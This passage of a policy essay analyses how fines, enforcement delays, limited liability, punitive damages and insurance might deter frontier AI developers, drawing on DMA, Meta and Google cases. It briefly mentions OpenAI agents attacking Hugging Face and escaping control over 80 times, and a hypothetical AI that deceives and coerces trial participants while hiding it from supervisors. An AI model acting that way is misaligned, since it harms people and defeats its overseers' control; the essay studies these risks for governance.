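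In July 2026 the Commission again found that Google favoured its own services in search results. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* reports that the decision covers nine services, including shopping, the subject of the 2017 fine. The DMA is stricter than the competition law behind the earlier fine, so a design that satisfied the Commission in 2018 could be illegal in 2024. The new finding therefore does not prove that Google paid the fine and carried on as before, though the Commission says it took "recurrence" into account in setting the new fines.

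Google seems to have responded more to the threat of further penalties than to the fine itself. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) notes that Google had already started testing new search layouts and changed its app store terms. The decision gave Google 60 days to comply or risk daily penalties. The DMA limits those to 5 percent of average daily turnover, or about $55 million a day for Alphabet. At that rate, they would exceed the original fine in less than three weeks. The Straits Times reports that daily penalties now look unlikely because regulators are satisfied with Google's progress.

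After Apple and Meta were fined under the DMA in 2025, Apple rewrote its European app store terms on the day its 60-day deadline expired, and Meta agreed later that year to offer Europeans a version of its services with less personalised advertising. Each fine was less than 0.2 percent of the company's revenue, but the orders that came with the fines carried daily penalties, which neither company could treat as a one-time fee.

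### What Meta conceded to avoid a verdict

Meta's settlement with the states in August 2026 brought the largest product changes of any case in the table. *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections, pay $17 billion* (Smalley, 2026) lists the terms that California Attorney General Bonta announced. Meta will limit users under 18 to two hours a day, lock them out between midnight and 6 a.m., hide reactions to their posts and offer them a feed without algorithmic personalisation. Bonta said these reforms mattered far more than the money.

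Meta accepted these terms days into a trial in which, Fischer reports, a verdict could have cost it more than $1.4 trillion. That was almost Meta's entire market value, which Hong (2026) puts at $1.46 trillion in *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger than the second*. A risk-neutral company would pay about $17.1 billion to avoid a 1.2 percent chance of losing $1.4 trillion, before counting the cost of the product changes. A court was unlikely to award the full amount, but Meta could not be sure how much less it would award.

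This case gives some support to Becker's view that a rare but enormous penalty can change behaviour, but it depended on conditions that most AI cases lack. Millions of young users meant millions of possible violations, years of investigation had produced internal documents, and almost every state had joined.

The New Mexico Department of Justice announced in August that a judge in the state's separate child-safety case had ordered Meta to pay $942 million and overhaul its protections for children. In both cases, the authorities obtained money and an order to change the product. Bonta seeks the same combination in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

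### Industries where penalties have worked

Well-publicised cases are a poor sample, because reporters cover companies that broke the law and regulators that caught them. Studies that follow a whole industry, including its law-abiding firms, can provide better evidence of whether fines change firms' behaviour.

One of the best studies of fines, by Shimshack and Ward, found that a single fine against a paper mill reduced violations across a whole state. Every large mill in the United States has to measure its own discharges and report them monthly, so the economists could compare more than 200 mills before and after regulators fined a mill in the same state. Warnings and other sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. In a 2008 paper, Shimshack and Ward found that fines also led mills already well within their limits to pollute less, apparently to keep a wider margin of safety.

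The fines in these studies were small, often tens of thousands of dollars, and they worked because complying was cheap too. Regulators also had many mills to watch and new data every month. Frontier developers' duties to publish safety reports and disclose incidents most resemble this case, because the gain from a violation is modest and outsiders can check compliance. The results are weak evidence about how fines would affect a violation worth $100 billion. The studies also rely on the mills' own reports, so some of the improvement might be better concealment. Shimshack and Ward thought this unlikely, partly because managers who falsify reports can go to prison.

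In a review published by the Campbell Collaboration, a network that collects evidence on social policy, Simpson and colleagues examined dozens of studies and found that combined measures had clearer effects than single ones. New laws by themselves had little effect. The reviewers warned that many of the studies had weak designs and that few were true experiments, since regulators rarely choose at random which companies to punish. The DMA cases also combined a fine, an order, continuing supervision and the threat of daily penalties.

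### Losses beyond the fine

A company can also lose customers, lenders and partners when the public learns of a violation. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin measured this loss for 585 companies that American regulators had accused of misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. The companies lost 38 percent of their market value on average when the news came out. After subtracting the part of the fall that corrected an inflated share price and the part that reflected expected fines and lawsuits, the economists attributed the rest, about two-thirds of the total, to lost reputation. This reputational loss was more than seven times as large as all the legal penalties.

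Reputational losses could matter greatly for deterrence because they require only exposure. If d is the chance of detection and R is the reputational loss, a violation stops being worthwhile when

p × F + d × R > G

In the earlier example, a developer gained $2.6 billion from an early release and had a 40 percent chance of being detected. A reputational loss above $6.5 billion, or 0.4 percent of Anthropic's value at its listing, would deter that release even without a fine. Without any reputational loss, deterrence required a fine of $29 billion, more than the New Mexico judgment. The illegal training run had a gain of $100 billion and a 60 percent chance of detection, so deterring it without a fine would take a reputational loss above $167 billion, or 11 percent of Anthropic's value. A developer that suffered as badly as the companies in the accounting study would lose about 25 percent of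 its value.

But those companies had deceived the investors and business partners they depended on. By contrast, Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found no sign of a reputational loss in their 2005 paper on 478 environmental violations. Share prices fell by about as much as the companies expected to pay in legal penalties. Pollution mostly hurts people who don't buy from the polluter, so customers have little reason to leave.

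During the Cambridge Analytica scandal in March 2018, Facebook's shares fell by about 18 percent in under two weeks, a loss of roughly $95 billion and far more than the eventual fine. The shares had recovered by May. Facebook had misled its users, but its revenue came from advertisers, who kept buying ads, and that revenue grew by 37 percent in 2018.

Most of the violations that worry AI regulators resemble pollution more than accounting fraud. If a developer skips tests for weapons risks, it endangers the public, but its customers get the model sooner. An illegal training run may give them a better one. Customers have more reason to leave a developer that leaks their data or whose agents damage their systems. Investors might also punish a company that hid a large legal risk from them, which is one argument for requiring listed developers to disclose safety violations in their accounts. The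 reputational loss from endangering the public is probably well below the 11 percent that would deter the illegal training run.

### Violations that never happen

None of the record penalties in the table ended a company's disputes with regulators, but that doesn't mean the threat of fines fails. Suppose a company has 20 chances a year to profit by breaking a rule, and would take ten of them without any threat of punishment but takes two with it. If regulators catch half the violations, the public hears about one case a year and concludes that the company ignores the law, because it doesn't hear about the eight violations the threat prevented. Large companies with many products also have more chances to break rules than small ones, so they will keep appearing in lists of offenders even if they are more careful than average.

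Occasionally the prevented conduct is visible. In 2023 Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after the Irish privacy regulator asked for more information, and Meta kept its social network Threads out of the EU for five months because of uncertainty over the DMA. Neither delay involved a fine. These examples call for some caution, because companies that dislike a law have a reason to blame it for delays that would have happened anyway.

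Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found more systematic evidence in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). They tracked how more than 27,000 popular websites shared visitors' data with outside services, such as advertising networks, when the EU's main privacy law took effect in May 2018. The law allows fines of up to 4 percent of turnover, but regulators had not yet imposed any. Within a week, websites had cut the number of outside services they used for European visitors by 15 percent. By the end of the year, the number had returned to its original level, and regulators had still not imposed a large fine.

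## Penalties that arrive late

A developer starts to gain within weeks or months of breaking a rule but may not pay the fine for years. It can use the money in the meantime, so the fine costs it less than the announced amount. Becker's inequality leaves out this delay and compares the gain and the fine as if they arrived on the same day.

### Discounting a fine

Economists compare sums of money at different dates by discounting the later ones. If r is the yearly return that the firm could earn on its money, a fine F that it pays after T years weighs only

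F ÷ (1 + r)^T

today. The firm therefore violates when

G > p × F ÷ (1 + r)^T

A $10 billion fine paid seven years after the violation has a present value of about $3.8 billion at a discount rate of 15 percent. The firm could set aside $3.8 billion on the day of the violation, invest it at 15 percent and pay the whole fine out of the proceeds. At 30 percent it would need only $1.6 billion. The table shows the present value of the same fine for other delays and rates.

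| Delay | At 5 percent | At 15 percent | At 30 percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | $9.1 billion | $7.6 billion | $5.9 billion |
| 7 years | $7.1 billion | $3.8 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 14 years | $5.1 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.25 billion |

To make up for the delay, a legislature would have to multiply the fine by (1 + r)^T. In the earlier example, deterring the early release took a fine of $29 billion. If the company pays seven years later and discounts at 15 percent, the fine must exceed $77 billion. For the illegal training run, the figure rises from $529 billion to $1.4 trillion. That slightly overstates the problem, because such a run may bring in nothing for a year, and only the time between the gain and the fine matters. With a six-year gap, the figure is $1.2 trillion.

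### Why a developer might discount steeply

A company's discount rate depends partly on what it pays for capital. Alphabet can probably raise money at 10 percent or less, while venture investors often want 25 percent or more from a young company. A delayed fine lets a laboratory that relies on venture money keep using the amount it owes at a lower cost than raising the same amount from investors.

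Managers may discount future penalties more steeply than their shareholders do. Chief executives of large American companies typically stay about five years, so a successor will often be in charge when a fine arrives seven years after a violation. This matters less for frontier developers, because founders still run several of them and expect to stay.

The belief that the decisive period is near could matter more than either. Suppose a developer thinks the race will be over in three years, and that spending another $10 billion on computing now would raise its chance of winning a $2 trillion prize by one percentage point. That extra point is worth $20 billion, so each dollar is worth two if the firm can spend it before the race ends. A $10 billion fine after seven years is then equivalent to losing $1.9 billion today, rather than $3.8 billion. A chief executive who expects transformative AI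 soon might be quite indifferent to a fine in the 2030s.

### Delay and non-payment

Discounting accounts only for the delay before the company pays. The chance that it never pays lowers the sanction probability, p, instead. A court may annul the fine, the company may go bankrupt, or it may win the race and escape punishment.

A high discount rate and doubt that a fine will ever be collected can look the same from outside. If a fine has a 10 percent chance of lapsing each year, it has a 48 percent chance of surviving seven years. A firm with a discount rate of 15 percent would then value a $10 billion fine due in seven years at $1.8 billion today. A firm with a discount rate of 28 percent would value it at the same amount if payment were certain. A regulator who used the 28 percent rate and also lowered p to account for lapsing would count the same risk twice.

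The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Interest at 15 percent would cancel the effect of time for this firm and raise the weight of the fine to $4.8 billion. It would not recover the other $5.2 billion, because a lapsed fine accrues no interest.

### How long cases take

In November 2010 the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2010) announced an investigation of Google's search results "as a matter of priority". The decision against Google's shopping service came six and a half years later, on 27 June 2017. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024), Google lost its first appeal on 10 November 2021 and its last on 10 September 2024, nearly 14 years after the Commission announced the investigation.

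The Intel case took longer still. The Commission opened its investigation in 2004, according to LexBlog, and fined the company €1.06 billion in May 2009 for conduct between 2002 and 2007. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Microprocessors market* (2025) lists what followed. The General Court upheld the fine in 2014, the Court of Justice sent the case back in 2017, and the General Court annulled most of the decision in 2022. The Commission imposed a new fine of €376 million in 2023 for the remaining unlawful conduct, and the General Court cut it to €237 million in December 2025. Intel argued that the long proceedings justified a lower fine, but the judges disagreed, according to Macfarlanes' *Intel saga may finally be at an end*.

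American settlements can be much faster. The FTC confirmed in March 2018 that it was investigating Facebook over Cambridge Analytica, announced the $5 billion settlement in July 2019 and won a judge's approval in April 2020. Cases that go to trial, such as the Justice Department's lawsuit over Google's search business, are slower. The remedy in that case is court orders rather than a fine.

| Case | Investigation begins | First decision or settlement | Latest judgment or approval | Time so far |
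| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Shopping, EU | November 2010 | June 2017 | September 2024 | 13.8 years |
| Intel, EU | 2004 | May 2009 | December 2025 | about 21 years |
| Facebook, FTC | March 2018 | July 2019 | April 2020 | 2.1 years |
| Google Search, US Justice Department | August 2019 | August 2024 | December 2025, now on appeal | 6.3 years |

These times leave out the period before the authorities noticed anything, so the full enforcement lag is longer.

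OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra about two months later, in September. At that pace, the Facebook case would have lasted through a dozen releases and the Google Shopping case through about 80. By the final judgment, the model at issue would have been obsolete for years, and the developer would have spent the proceeds on newer models.

Cases about AI safety rules may move faster than antitrust cases, at least when the rule requires a developer to publish a document. Proving that the document is missing a risk tier doesn't require economic analysis of a market. Bonta sued OpenAI about four months after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, though the trial and any appeals are still to come.

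### Interest, guarantees and escrow

Interest can offset the delay in paying a fine, but the rate is rarely close to a racing firm's discount rate. Alphabet recorded a $2.7 billion charge for the Shopping fine when the Commission announced it, and paid $3.0 billion in cash only in the third quarter of 2024. If the difference was all interest, the rate was about 1.5 percent a year. At a discount rate of 15 percent, the payment was worth only $1.1 billion on the day of the decision.

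Interest also starts too late, because it usually runs from the decision rather than the violation. Suppose a $10 billion fine follows the timetable of the Shopping case, with r at 15 percent. At 1.5 percent interest, the fine is worth $1.6 billion when discounted to the opening of the investigation. Raising the interest to 15 percent, the rate on Meta's debt to New Mexico, increases that to only $4.0 billion, because no interest accrues for the first six and a half years. A legislature could backdate interest to the violation, though companies would reasonably object to paying for a regulator's delays.

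With escrow, a company pays early, and a neutral third party holds the money until the case ends. The company loses the use of the money as soon as it pays. In May 2024 Google paid an escrow agent the money for its app store settlement with the states, and at the end of 2025 the court still had not given final approval.

Intel paid its European fine in 2009, while it was appealing, so it felt the penalty long before the courts had finished. Early payment moves the risk of a successful appeal to the regulator. After the annulment, the Commission had to return the money and paid Intel another €515 million to settle a dispute over interest (Crofts, 2025, *Intel gets EUR515 million from EU Commission over annulled fine interest*). That was more than twice the fine Intel now owes.

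A company in the EU can avoid early payment by giving a bank guarantee, which is a bank's promise to pay if the company loses and fails to pay. Alphabet's *Commitments and Contingencies* reports that Google did this in late 2025 for its €3.0 billion fine over online advertising. A guarantee protects the authorities against non-payment but does little to offset the effect of delay, because Google keeps the cash in the meantime and pays the bank only a fee. Escrow is the stronger deterrent for a developer that values money now much more than money later. Neither a guarantee nor escrow helps during the investigation, when nobody yet knows how much the company will owe.

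### Orders before the final judgment

Daily penalties make delay expensive, but many, including those under the DMA, start only after the regulator has reached a decision and the company has missed a deadline.

Interim measures are orders that a court or regulator makes while a case is still open. European competition law allows them when the Commission finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. The Commission has seldom used this power, perhaps because officials dislike defending an order in court before they have finished their investigation. Its order against the chipmaker Broadcom in October 2019 was the first in almost two decades. The AI Act gives the Commission a more direct power over general-purpose models. It can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses.

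Companies can also delay orders by appealing. In December 2023 a jury found that Google's app store had broken American antitrust law, in a case brought by the games company Epic. The judge ordered changes in October 2024 and then paused them during the appeal. Google made the changes in October 2025, 22 months after the verdict. But in the EU, an appeal does not normally suspend the Commission's decision.

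### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

The US government has shown that it can stop a model within days of its release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received an order from the Commerce Department under export control law. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including its own foreign employees. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* reports that Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

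The US Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions in a letter dated 30 June (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

An order like this lowers the other side of the inequality, the gain G, by ending the conduct while it is still profitable. In the earlier example, releasing a model a month before tests were complete was worth $2.6 billion. If the gain builds up evenly and an order ends the release after three days, the company keeps about $260 million. The fine needed to deter the violation falls from $29 billion to $2.9 billion, and discounting hardly matters because so little gain is left.

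But the June order was not a penalty, and the government had not accused Anthropic of breaking any rule. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The demonstration it reviewed found a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and the quick reversal does not settle who was right. Still, an agency that acts in three days will make more mistakes than a court that takes three years. Like wrongful fines, frequent mistakes would give careful developers a reason to leave.

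Emergency orders also depend on someone noticing the danger. Commerce could act against Fable 5 because Anthropic had released it to the public, but it could not act against a training run it did not know about.

Several bills would give emergency orders a firmer legal basis. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The SAFE AI Act draft would let the Commerce Secretary issue orders to halt almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. At its recent pace, OpenAI would have made about nine more releases by then.

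The emergency power would fill only part of that gap. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office describes it as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A developer that skipped a test or released a model too early, without causing an emergency, would face no new federal penalty in the meantime.

### Whether firms respond before they pay

A good objection to this arithmetic is that companies often change their behaviour long before they pay, and investors don't wait for a final judgment either. Google changed its shopping results in September 2017, three months after the Commission's decision and seven years before the last appeal failed. A Google spokesperson told Euronews (2024) that those changes had sent billions of clicks to more than 800 rival services. In its AdSense advertising case, Google made the changes before the Commission announced its decision.

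Accounting rules also bring the cost forward. A listed American company must record a loss once it is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. If the loss is only reasonably possible, the company must still disclose it. A manager who plans to leave in two years may therefore see a fine reduce this quarter's profit and the share price, even if the company pays it after the manager has left.

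This helps most with violations that continue after a regulator objects. Google responded quickly to the 2017 decision, in which the Commission threatened daily penalties unless it complied within 90 days, but the investigation had already lasted six and a half years. A developer that finishes an illegal training run in three months has no conduct left to change by the time the regulator objects.

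Disclosure is also patchier than the rules suggest. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts, and companies that do can report that they are unable to estimate a loss. Alphabet reported this about the Commission's DMA investigations in the accounts it filed in February 2026, nearly two years after the investigations began. Five months later the Commission fined it €890 million. Investors can guess at the fine when they know about an investigation, but they can't account for a violation that nobody has discovered.

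Investors who know about a case also discount the fine, but probably at a lower rate than a manager who thinks the race will end in three years. A falling share price can therefore make that manager take a late fine more seriously. At a 5 percent discount rate, a $10 billion fine that is certain to be paid in seven years should lower the company's value by about $7.1 billion. That is less than half a percent of Anthropic's value at its listing, and its shares have moved by far more than that in a single week.

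## Firms that cannot pay what they owe

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full amount of a fine or damages award, and the part it can't pay does nothing to deter it. The worst disasters that frontier developers might cause would cost more than any of these companies is worth, so even rich developers can be judgment-proof.

### The judgment-proof problem

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how a shortage of assets changes a company's behaviour. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets releases a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the developer can lose only its $2 billion, so its expected loss is 1 percent of that, or $20 million. The other $980 million of expected harm falls on the victims, or on taxpayers who help them.

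The developer will therefore release the model if it expects to earn more than $20 million, even though the release does more good than harm only if its benefits exceed $1 billion. It will also spend too little on safety. A precaution that costs $100 million and halves the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm, but it would reduce the developer's own expected losses by only $10 million. The developer also gains nothing by limiting the harm from a disaster to $50 billion instead of $100 billion, since either amount would bankrupt it.

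In symbols, let x be what a firm spends on precautions, r(x) the risk of an accident after that spending, H the harm and A the firm's assets. Society is best off when the firm minimises x + r(x) × H. The firm instead minimises

x + r(x) × min(A, H)

where min(A, H) is the smaller of the two amounts.

This analysis assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and Shavell showed that this makes the problem less severe. Suppose a precaution costs $15 million and halves the risk. Under strict liability, it saves the developer only $10 million, so the developer skips it. Under negligence, if a court would treat the precaution as reasonable care, taking it removes the developer's whole $20 million exposure, so the developer takes it. The developer would still skip the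 $100 million precaution, which costs five times its exposure.

Fines have the same weakness. The firm violates a rule when

G > p × min(F, A)

so the largest gain that any fine can deter is the firm's assets multiplied by the sanction probability. Using the earlier estimate of 0.19 for an illegal training run, that limit is about $6 billion for Safe Superintelligence at its 2025 valuation of $32 billion. For Anthropic at its listing it is $285 billion. The run was worth $100 billion, so Anthropic could in principle pay a fine large enough to deter it, while the smaller laboratory could not.

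The race can make this worse. An earlier calculation put the necessary fine at $308 billion, assuming that only a loser is punished and that losing leaves a firm with nothing. A firm with nothing can't pay a fine of any size, so under those assumptions no fine deters the violation. A valuable second place helps deterrence because it reduces the gain from winning and leaves the loser with money to pay a fine.

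### What limited liability does for investors

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they invested in a company. If the company owes more than it has, its creditors and victims can't normally collect the rest from the shareholders.

Investors in a start-up have a reason to favour risky projects because they can lose only what the company is worth. For example, a start-up worth $2 billion might consider releasing a model with weak safeguards. The release has a 90 percent chance of adding $1 billion to the company's value and a 10 percent chance of causing $50 billion in harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, far more than the expected gain of $900 million. But the shareholders would lose only their $2 billion, an expected loss of $200 million, so they come out $700 million ahead on average. If they had to pay for all of the harm, they would stop the release.

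An investor who holds small stakes in many start-ups has even less to fear from one of them going bankrupt. The founders may be more careful, since they often have most of their wealth in a single company.

Borrowing can protect investors further. A lender with a claim on particular property, such as a data centre, is normally repaid from that property before accident victims receive anything from it. A developer that borrows against its chips and pays the cash to shareholders has less left for victims, even though it still runs the same machines.

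### Very rich companies

Great wealth only raises the level of harm at which a company becomes judgment-proof. Friedman's points of comparison are Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States $16 trillion. The table compares both figures with the values of three companies, using Alphabet's approximate value after its shares fell in October 2026.

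| Company | Value | Share of $125 billion it could pay | Share of $16 trillion it could pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe Superintelligence | $32 billion | 26% | 0.2% |
| Anthropic | $1.5 trillion | all | 9% |
| Alphabet | $3.8 trillion | all | 24% |

These percentages make Anthropic look more able to pay than it is. Most of its market value comes from profits that investors expect in the future, and a disaster caused by its model would destroy many of those profits. If its shares lost 90 percent of their value, the company would be worth $150 billion, barely enough to pay for damage on the scale of Hurricane Katrina.

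Nobody would be left to sue a developer that caused human extinction. Even a much smaller catastrophe could bankrupt the developer, and any harm beyond that point makes no difference to its finances, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* points out. A developer that fears a lawsuit will therefore work hard to prevent accidents costing a few billion dollars, but may neglect risks a thousand times larger.

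### Evidence from polluters and oil drillers

Companies take more risks when they can avoid paying for the harm they cause. The best evidence comes from pollution, where American law makes companies pay to clean up toxic sites, often long after the damage was done.

In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it easier for parent companies to escape these costs. Courts in some regions had required a parent to pay for an insolvent subsidiary's site if the parent controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Court ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had directly run the polluting plant. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compared plants in the regions where the law changed with plants elsewhere that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection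 released 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground. They also made 15 to 17 percent fewer pollution-preventing improvements to their production processes, but their output and employment hardly changed.

The increase came mainly from financially weak subsidiaries, as Shavell's theory predicts, and from parents that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. A developer with several large fines outstanding might likewise reason that one more makes no difference. The effect was modest, but the legal change was also modest, since the subsidiaries themselves remained fully liable.

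In 2001, by contrast, Texas required oil and gas drillers to obtain private cover for damage they couldn't pay for themselves, and insurers charged more to drillers with little money or poor safety records. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that small drillers then broke water-protection rules noticeably less often, while large drillers, who could already pay for their accidents, behaved much as before. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst records left the industry. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), the study behind these findings, concludes that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

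A company can also avoid liability by handing dangerous work to a firm with little money. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied industries where workers fall ill many years after exposure to a hazard. By then a small contractor may have closed and paid out its profits. They found that greater exposure to lawsuits tended to increase the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, by Anna Alberini and David Austin, suggests that strict liability for pollution may have led small firms to specialise in riskier processes, but didn't necessarily increase their number. It also finds that strict liability made pollution releases rarer and less severe overall.

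More recent evidence comes from old oil wells, which their owners must seal when production ends. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a study of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Five years after a sale, idle wells that had been sold were 5 percentage points less likely to be properly sealed than wells that had not, and wells sold to small firms were the least likely to be. Some sales make sense because the buyer can run old wells more cheaply, but a sale also lets a seller that could afford the sealing avoid the cost if the buyer later goes bankrupt. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes one such buyer, Remnant, which took over oil fields in 2015, filed for bankruptcy within four years and left 401 wells across New Mexico.

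Frontier training requires billions of dollars' worth of chips, so it can't move to a tiny contractor as easily as hazardous factory work can. But a parent company could own the chips and lease them to a subsidiary with few assets. Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and xAI all belong to larger companies that could arrange this. The pollution study suggests that clear rules on when a parent must pay would matter even if the subsidiary's own duties stayed the same.

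### Punitive damages for near misses

Nobody can collect damages after the worst disasters, so the law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to make developers pay for the risk of such disasters when their systems cause smaller harms. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million.

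The jury also finds that deploying such a deceptive system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000 in compensation, even though the catastrophe never happened.

Another of Weil's articles, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each plaintiff's share, S:

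S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm for which damages would be too large for anyone to collect, here $2 billion. CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. The last fraction measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is related to the catastrophic risk. EP is high if precautions against that injury would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average for all such injuries. If everyone's injuries are equally related to the risk, the fraction is 1 and each of the hundred participants receives $20 million. A developer can't escape the penalty by preventing only the small accidents that end in court, because the award depends on the remaining catastrophic risk.

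The size of the award depends on how the jury measures CT. Suppose the clinical-trial accident had only a 10 percent chance of happening. For the developer to pay $2 billion on average, the award must be $20 billion when the accident happens. The formula gives that award if CT is the expected harm before deployment, which is $1 million. But the article also suggests using the harm the system actually did, $10 million, in which case the developer would pay only $200 million on average. With the $20 billion award, a small company could be judgment-proof against the near miss too.

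One objection is that a jury can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects estimates to vary wildly between courts, and adds that developers may find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Weil replies that a regulator needs the same estimate to decide how strict its rules should be. A jury also knows more than the regulator did, because it has seen how the system failed. Safety researchers could help by testing whether a model can cause a particular disaster and how likely it would be to.

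The scheme also depends on near misses, and Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that it fails where a catastrophe is likely to come without warning. The record since then is somewhat encouraging. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without causing a catastrophe, and the company told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. But only someone who has been injured can sue, and many of these incidents may have injured nobody. State courts or a legislature would also have to drop the usual requirement of malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and the award in the clinical-trial case would still have to fall within the constitutional limits on such damages.

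### Lawsuits or regulation

Weil was responding to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that lawsuits should supplement regulation. Tort law, which lets people sue for injuries, already requires developers to take reasonable care. They think it fills gaps while regulators are still writing rules, and later gives companies a reason to do more than those rules require. But if they had to choose one, they would choose regulation.

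The judgment-proof problem is one of the main reasons lawsuits may fail to deter AI developers. A company can't pay more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no additional incentive to prevent harm beyond that amount. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think full liability would be unfair, and victims might struggle to trace an injury to a particular model. The companies most eager to release a model may also be those that most underestimate its dangers, and the threat of a lawsuit won't deter managers who are sure that nothing will go wrong.

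Weil thinks the law should rely mainly on lawsuits rather than regulation, because developers know much more about their systems than regulators do. Regulators cannot write rules that would make a very capable system safe, since nobody yet knows how to build a safe one. A rule can require a known test, but a company that must pay for its risks has a reason to invent a better one. Strict liability also spares courts the difficult question of what counts as reasonable care. Weil responds to the overconfidence argument by proposing compulsory insurance, so that a developer must convince an insurer as well as itself.

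Both sides accept that legislatures should clarify liability, and Weil leaves several problems to other policies, including election interference and the effects of publishing a model for anyone to modify. They disagree mainly about who is more likely to find the right precautions and how well a court can price a disaster that didn't happen.

Regulation works better than tort law when the precaution is already known. Shavell notes that safety rules work directly when a company must follow them before it may operate, since this doesn't depend on what it can pay later. Rules enforced only by fines lack this advantage, because a judgment-proof company can ignore any part of a fine it can't pay, just as it can with damages. Tort law is more useful for precautions that no regulator has thought of, provided that the developer has enough money to fear a lawsuit.

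### Making rivals pay the excess

Money could also come from the rest of the industry. Under Friedman's shared residual liability, the developer that causes a catastrophe pays first, and the other frontier developers pay what it can't. The scheme is modeled on American guaranty associations, through which insurance companies cover claims against a failed competitor.

If the developer with $2 billion in assets caused a $100 billion disaster, its rivals would owe the remaining $98 billion, divided according to how risky each of them is. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from computing power, model size and AI revenue. Based only on Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity, OpenAI would owe about $27 billion, Google DeepMind $26 billion, Anthropic $19 billion, Meta $16 billion and SpaceXAI $10 billion. If the disaster had a 1 percent chance of happening, OpenAI's expected share would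 be about $270 million. OpenAI would then have a good reason to give the smaller developer a $50 million safety tool that halved the risk.

Friedman suggests that companies might respond by agreeing on common safety practices and outside audits, and by sharing tools that each would otherwise have kept to itself or never built. They could also insure one another and charge reckless companies more for coverage.

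One worry is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else bears the cost. Friedman's main answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. In the example, that company still loses its entire $2 billion, so its incentive to avoid harm is as weak as before. Other people already bear the losses above that amount under current law, and rivals are better placed than the public to do something about them.

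However, they may not be able to do enough. Developers keep their training methods secret, and OpenAI can't easily inspect a competitor's unreleased model. Established companies might also use safety as a pretext to exclude small competitors, so an exemption from competition law would be risky. The combined fund is also limited, because Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI together are worth roughly $8 trillion, or half the cost of the pandemic, before any fall in their share prices.

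### Compulsory insurance and bonds

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance unless the law requires it. Full cover for the $100 billion disaster would cost the developer at least $1 billion, but would protect it from an expected loss of only $20 million. Almost all of the premium would pay for harm that other people would otherwise bear. Shavell proved that a risk-neutral company in this position never buys insurance voluntarily.

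Compulsory insurance makes the developer pay for the whole $1 billion in advance through its premium. If the insurer can see how careful the developer is, the $100 million precaution that halves the risk cuts the premium by $500 million, so the developer takes it.

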